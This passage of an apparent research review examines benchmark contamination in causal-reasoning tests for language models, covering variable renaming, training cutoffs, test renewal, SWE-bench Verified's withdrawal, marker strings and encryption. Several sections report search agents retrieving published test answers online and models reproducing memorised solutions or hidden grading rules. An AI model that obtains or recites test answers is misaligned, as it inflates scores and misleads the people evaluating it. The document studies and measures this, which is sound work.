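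### Renaming can make any text harder

A follow-up, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), gives further reasons for caution. On 1,000 CLadder questions of all three kinds, four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had gaps of only 1.0 to 2.2 points, and every confidence interval included zero. (Another table gives 2.4 and 2.8 points for two of these models.) The models scored 53% to 57% on the original questions, so they too had little room to fall.

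The gap also depends on the replacement names. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 1.0 point when the variables were called "foo", "bar" and so on, 3.5 with X1 and X2, and 8.5 with VAR_A and VAR_B. All three schemes remove the same familiar words, so unless the differences are due to chance, they must come at least partly from how well the model handles the symbols.

Yu then replaced object names with symbols in two kinds of logic puzzle that don't involve causation. On 100 puzzles about putting objects in order, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-14B barely changed. On 20 puzzles about coloured objects, they fell by 20 and 45 points respectively. The samples are small, but the results cast doubt on the claim that such a gap shows recall of causal facts, since knowing about books doesn't help a model work out which of five books is second from the left. The scores may have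 dropped because symbols are harder to keep track of.

A small amount of further training closed the gap on CLadder. Yu trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 CLadder questions in both versions and tested it on 200 others. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with symbols. Yu concludes that the renamed text still contained the information the model needed, and that the model had failed to use it before this training. But the training and test questions came from the same generator, so the model may have learned CLadder's patterns instead of a better way to read symbols. On CRASS, which wasn't part of the training, the gap shrank from 34.0 to 24.8 points.

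### Neutral names in causal diagrams

Replacing names can be more informative when the new names keep the original meaning. KaPatel and colleagues did this in the second of two experiments that tested whether GPT-5.2 was recalling published diagrams when it drafted its own for DMCD.

The published diagram of the chemical plant already uses the names X1, X2 and so on. The team therefore removed the descriptions and gave the model only those names, and the F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07. A model that had memorised the published diagram might have reproduced it from the names, but thousands of papers use X1 and X2, so the names alone may not have been enough for the model to retrieve this one.

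In the second experiment, the team changed the wording but kept the meaning. For the data on exchanges between land and air, they gave the variables neutral names, thoroughly reworded the descriptions, and removed the dataset's name from the prompt. The F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.79. It was as high as 0.88 on the computer-monitoring data, but it fell on data about a messaging system, from 0.42 to 0.33 in one version and from 0.61 to 0.49 in another.

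Together, the two experiments suggest that GPT-5.2 relies on what the variables mean, not on their exact labels. They don't show whether it infers each causal link or recalls it from training data. A model trained on text saying that sunlight warms the air can draw an arrow from sunlight to air temperature whatever the variables are called, and that text could be a textbook or the paper that published the diagram.

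*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Ather and colleagues, 2026) examines separately how a causal network's name and the descriptions of its variables affect a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the direction of links in well-known networks under four conditions: with full information, without the network's name, with anonymous variables, and with the descriptions shuffled among the variables. It did best with full information. Shuffling the descriptions hurt its performance far more than removing the network's name, which shows that the model was using the descriptions. Mohsin and colleagues still call the comparison "not a clean test" of whether the networks were in the training data. A model might recognise a famous network from its variables alone.

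In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated how easily it could identify each network. Disguising the names made several networks much harder to identify. But networks that were easier to identify did not benefit noticeably more from the language model's help, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.18. Most of the causal information seemed to come from the ordinary meaning of words like "rainfall" and "runoff". The reported p-values imply a sample of at most about 25 networks, too few to rule out a moderate link. The ratings may also be unreliable, because the model was judging its own ability to recognise each network.

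### When familiar facts give the wrong answer

Recalling a fact usually helps a model on Caliper, so a lower score without familiar names is a sign of recall. Recall should instead hurt on Kasetty and colleagues' intervention questions about pairs like altitude and temperature. These prompts list every causal link, so the model needs no outside knowledge.

They also tested four GPT models on four types of question about graphs with three variables. The variables were again random letters, familiar Tübingen pairs or mismatched names. Of the 16 combinations of model and question type, the models did worse with familiar pairs than with letters in five, better in one, and equally well in ten. No difference was larger than two answers out of 15. The models did worse with mismatched names than with familiar pairs in nine combinations and better in two.

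The team concludes that the GPT models don't rely purely on memorised relations, but one result suggests that familiar facts can still interfere. In some graphs, age affects both altitude and temperature, and the prompt lists no link between them. When the intervention was on age, GPT-4-turbo scored 96% with letters as variable names and 62% with familiar names. A model that kept answering that altitude affects temperature would lose points this way. But GPT-4-turbo also scored only 73% with mismatched names, so meaningful words may have distracted it even when they didn't form a known pair. GPT-4 scored 100% with both letters and familiar names, and 93% with mismatched ones.

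### Familiar facts and leaked questions

A gap can appear in a model that has never seen the test. A model trained only on text from before CLadder's release could still have learned that smoking causes lung cancer and used that fact to answer a CLadder question about smoking. Replacing "smoking" with X1 would then lower its score. Caliper therefore tests reliance on familiar words, and a large gap doesn't establish contamination.

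A model can also have heavy exposure to a test's format and show no drop in score when the names are replaced. Yu further trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 CLadder questions with their answers, and the resulting model scored slightly higher with symbols than with the original names. A model whose training data included renamed copies of a test could likewise show no gap.

Changing the numbers is a more direct check for memorised answers. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes the numbers in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and recalculates the answers. The story and the solution steps stay the same, but a model that recites the old answer gets the new question wrong. Nearly all the models scored about 10 points lower, and faulty questions could account for only about 3 of those points. For CLadder questions, the program added a counterfactual assumption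 instead of changing the numbers. This lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but it also made the questions harder.

On a yes-or-no test, new numbers are useful only if they reverse the answer. The table shows how accuracy should change under each explanation.

| The model relies on | Names replaced | Numbers changed to reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked question and its answer | Falls if the model no longer recognises the question | Falls if the model repeats the old answer |
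| A familiar fact | Falls where the fact gave the right answer | Falls where the fact now gives the wrong answer |
| The graph and the numbers | No change | No change |

A leaked question and a familiar fact can produce the same pattern in both columns. To tell them apart, a designer could generate new CLadder questions on the same everyday topics and apply Caliper to both the published questions and the new ones. Familiar facts would help equally with both sets, but only the published questions could have leaked. If renaming lowered a model's score by 10 points on the published questions and 7 on the new ones, familiar facts and the awkwardness of symbols could explain 7 of the 10 points, and memory of the published questions could explain the other 3.

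## Keeping a test unseen as new models arrive

New models have later training cutoffs, so a causal test written from recent news gradually stops being useful for comparing the newest models. Designers can replace the questions, keep them secret, or ask developers not to train on them. Fresh questions give little protection if the model can search the web during the test.

### How long a dated test lasts

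A dated test expires for a new model when the model's training data runs past the test's source date. Researchers notice only once the model is released, so the test stays in use during the gap between cutoff and release. That gap was four to five months for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends in January 2026. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026, a gap of two to three months.

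The time for which a test is usable is then

usable life = time from source date to next cutoff + gap from that cutoff to release − time taken to build the test.

Fable 5 could not have read articles from 1 February 2026 in pre-training, but Fable 5.1, which came out seven months after that date, could. If designers needed three months to write, check and publish a test based on those articles, they could have used the test for four months. They could not have used a test based on articles from 1 June at all, because Fable 5.1 came out exactly three months later. Chi and colleagues presented CausalProbe-2024 more than seven months after its last article, so at this pace a new model could have read its articles before anyone outside the team saw the test.

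These figures come from one developer. A test that has to be new to every leading model expires as soon as any developer releases one whose training data reaches the test's date. Tests also don't expire at a steady rate. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training-data cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models, so articles from July may still be new to them.

Anthropic publishes two kinds of cutoff, and test designers need the later one. The "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says elsewhere that the model's training data runs to July 2025. A test written from April 2025 news would look safe by the first date, even though the model's training data could include all of that news.

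A test that is no longer valid for new models can still be used on old ones, as long as they remain available. Anthropic, for example, says it will not retire Fable 5 before June 9, 2027.

Expiry also means only that a model could have read the texts, and models differ widely in what they retain. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, released without the later stages of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other test questions it reproduced exactly, with options and answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, and the other three models reproduced none of it. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first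 place to last. That penalty is probably too harsh, since the model could presumably have answered some of those questions without having memorized them.

### Renewing the questions

One remedy is to keep adding new questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that LiveCodeBench's designers continually collect programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and score models by the problems' release dates. A model with a June 2026 training cutoff can then be judged on problems from July onwards. LiveBench covers more subjects and draws on mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles.

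Some evidence suggests that new problems help. In *Test of Time*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but the drop disappeared when another model reworded the problems. Memory of the original wording therefore probably raised the scores on the older problems.

In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to renewing a test with newly published questions. First, a new question can have old content, because exam questions and programming problems get republished. Second, renewal takes so much human work that it tends to lapse, and they say that two other renewed tests, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had barely changed recently. The first objection is particularly serious for causal tests, because a shop closure this week usually has the same kind of cause as one last year.

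Renewing a test also changes its difficulty, so scores from a March edition and a September edition are not directly comparable. Educational testers usually link two such editions through something that stays the same. For a language model test, that can be an older model whose training data predates both editions.

Suppose this older model scores 60% in March and 54% in September. It had seen neither edition, so the September questions are probably harder. A new model scores 70% in September. Setting that against the older model's 60% from March would understate the new model's lead, which is 16 points on the same questions. To estimate what the new model would have scored in March, one can work with odds (right answers divided by wrong ones):

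- older model: 60/40 = 1.50 in March and 54/46 = 1.17 in September, so the odds were 1.28 times as high in March
- new model: 70/30 = 2.33 in September, and 2.33 × 1.28 = 2.98, which corresponds to a March score of about 75%.

Simply adding six points would give 76%, but it would also turn a score of 97% into 103%. The linking method assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models alike, which is more believable with several older models than with one. On a multiple-choice test, scores should first be corrected for guessing. If a developer retires the older models before anyone has linked newer ones to them, the chain of comparisons ends.

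### Building questions from facts that have changed

Wu and colleagues tried to solve both problems with a program that writes questions only about facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. The program uses Wikidata, a public database of statements such as "Lionel Messi – member of sports team – Paris Saint-Germain", many of which have start and end dates.

1. The program looks for statements whose last part changed after the cutoff, such as Messi's move to Inter Miami. It drops cases where the new value is the same as the old one, as when a player returns to a former club.
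2. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the article's summary mentions both the player and the new team.
3. It fills in a template, "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and supplies the article as context.
4. For the multiple-choice version, it offers the new answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown".

Updating the test means downloading the latest copy of Wikidata and running the program again. Human checkers found about 97% of the answers correct.

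Most of the 12 models tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, even though the supplied article contained the answer. Over the period tested, Mistral Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. But the drop shows the effect of knowing the facts, and it could occur even if no model had seen a test question. A model that already knows the new fact can answer from memory, while one that remembers only the old fact has to follow the article instead. Some models' scores also began to fall before their cutoffs.

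Wu and colleagues' description of the test as "strictly contamination-free" is also too strong. Newspapers often report a transfer before it takes effect, so news of it can be in a model's training data before the official date.

The method would need a major change to produce a causal test. Wikidata records that Messi changed teams but not why, and general causal facts rarely change. A designer could use the database to find new events and write questions about their causes from the updated articles. Someone would have to check the answers by hand, which would bring back much of the work the program saves.

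### A public test withdrawn in 2026

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen to a popular test that nobody renews. Its 500 programming tasks are based on real problem reports from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes automatic checks. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it on February 23, 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

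To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original programmers' solution, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions while asking, so it could have given them away, but a second model checked the worst cases for that. OpenAI's statement gives examples but no count of leaked tasks, so it doesn't show how much the scores were inflated.

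The second reason is faulty checks. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the test. If those tasks are close to impossible for a model that hasn't seen the solution, such a model can't score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Contamination and faulty checks make each other worse. One task's checks require a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that has memorized the solution can thus pass a faulty check that a better programmer would fail. Causal tests with debatable answer keys have the same weakness, since a model that has seen the key will match it even where the key is wrong.

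OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder leaks on it. OpenAI later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Private, marked and encrypted tests

OpenAI also called for more privately written tests. Its example is GDPVal, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Tests like this are expensive, and outsiders can't check the quality of questions they never see. The questions also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer. Zečević and colleagues suspected that their physics questions had leaked this way.

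Hiding the grading rules from a model during a test isn't enough if the rules are available elsewhere. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer skills, that asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. The automatic checks require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. The model could have learned similar ranges from a harmony textbook, so this case alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found that the model listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only 6.

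A method that takes less work is to put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a public test and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, used one, but OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data and left the test out of its reported results. A marker works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies a question also copies the marker, and a forum post that discusses one question won't contain it.

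Encryption protects test files from automated collection without relying on developers' goodwill. Cheng and colleagues list public-key encryption, access permissions and bans on derivative datasets among the options. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, combines a marker string with a password-protected file. The password is public because it is meant to block web crawlers, not people. It does not protect copies that someone has unlocked and posted elsewhere. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base still reproduced 34.6% of the main GPQA set, while the other three base models reproduced none.

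### Models that search the web

A model with a search tool can look up material published after its training cutoff. In the bakery example, model A's training data ended before the newspaper article appeared, but with a search tool the model could find the article, or the published question with its answer.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents, models that look for information online before they answer, on three widely used tests. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the test itself, with answers, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. The team called this search-time contamination. When they blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped.

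Even if one site is blocked, an agent may find test answers on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical tests whose questions also circulate on exam-preparation sites and forums. They recorded every page that an agent called Tongyi Deep Research opened, and had another model judge whether the page gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the judging model found that the agent had opened such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions.

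These 507 questions had little effect on the agent's score. It answered about 95% of them correctly and 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, leaving out the 507 would lower its score from 87% to 85%. Without web search it scored 72%, so most of its gain from searching did not come from copied answers.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. This seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no link to a dataset or exam site (20.8%). But the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most, so the 4% is probably partly due to differences between the questions.

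They also tested commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could have added little to its score. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

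As with PubMedQA, the source texts for causal tests written from news or research papers are online before the questions exist, so renewing the test doesn't stop a search agent from finding them. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing a record of its searches. For a causal test, that collection would also have to exclude the source articles and other reports of the same events. Leban and colleagues avoided the problem in CausalDS by giving their agents invented data and no internet access.

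### METER, a causal test from 2026

For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what models had already learned, but they took none of these precautions with dates. METER has 4,145 passages, each with one question about a cause or effect stated in the text, one about an intervention and one about a counterfactual. Every question has five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average.

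The passages come from four datasets published between 2017 and 2023, consisting largely of news and Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and people edited them. The questions may therefore be new to a current model, but its training data could include the passages, as with model B in the bakery example.

Li and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen model pairs of events that are labeled as cause and effect in the datasets, but without the passage. They kept a pair only if all three models classified the events as not causally related. This filter and other quality checks removed over 90% of the original material.

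The filter is useful for removing familiar causal facts, but it does not show that the passages are new to the models. A model may fail to recognise a pair of events out of context but recall the article when given the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination.

The filter may also favour faulty questions. If a dataset wrongly labels two events as cause and effect, a good model will classify them as unrelated, and the filter will keep the pair. One of METER's printed samples looks like such a faulty question. According to its passage, Aimery of Cyprus may have become king around April or May 1196, "because" the Pope already addressed him as king that December. Here "because" introduces the historian's evidence rather than a cause. The question asks why Aimery took the title in the spring, and the answer marked correct is the Pope's letter from the following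 winter. An option marked wrong gives the more sensible causal order, in which taking the title led the Pope to call him king. Human reviewers approved the question, and nobody has reported how many others like it remain.

GPT-5 scored 93% on causes and effects, 82% on interventions and 72% on counterfactuals. Five students who answered a sample scored 96%, 93% and 91%. All three kinds of question use the same passages, which is an advantage over comparing separate tests, because exposure to the passages can't easily explain the decline in the models' scores. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, while the answers about stated causes came from the datasets. Some of the decline may therefore be due to less certain answer keys.

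An experiment on a small model, Qwen3-4B, suggests that reading the passage matters less for the harder questions. Li and colleagues stopped the model's early layers from passing information directly from the relevant sentences to the answer options. Accuracy fell from 83% to 58% on stated causes but barely changed on interventions and counterfactuals. The model may have used general knowledge or clues in the options, or the information may have reached the options by another route, such as through the question. A simple check would be to remove the passages and see how far scores stay above 20%.

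Some causal tests are easier to renew than METER. The CausalDS program can generate a new exam whenever a model comes out, and Vivalt can add economics papers as they appear.

### What a causal test paper should report

Readers can judge most of these problems for themselves if a paper gives them the following information.

- The source date of each text. The year in which someone released a dataset can be much later than the date of the articles in it.
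- The release date of the questions and answers, and whether the designers sent them to any commercial model before that.
- The training cutoff of each model tested, using the end of the training data and not the "reliable knowledge" date, and whether the model could search the web.
- Who or what wrote the questions, the wrong options and the answer key, and how often people disagreed with the key.
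- The chance level for each kind of question.
- Scores on a matched older set, written in the same way from texts that the models could have read.

The last item takes the most work, because the designers have to repeat the whole procedure on older texts, and both sets need to be large. If a model scores around 70%, the difference between its scores on two sets of 250 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is too wide to detect most of the effects in this field. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin is about four points.
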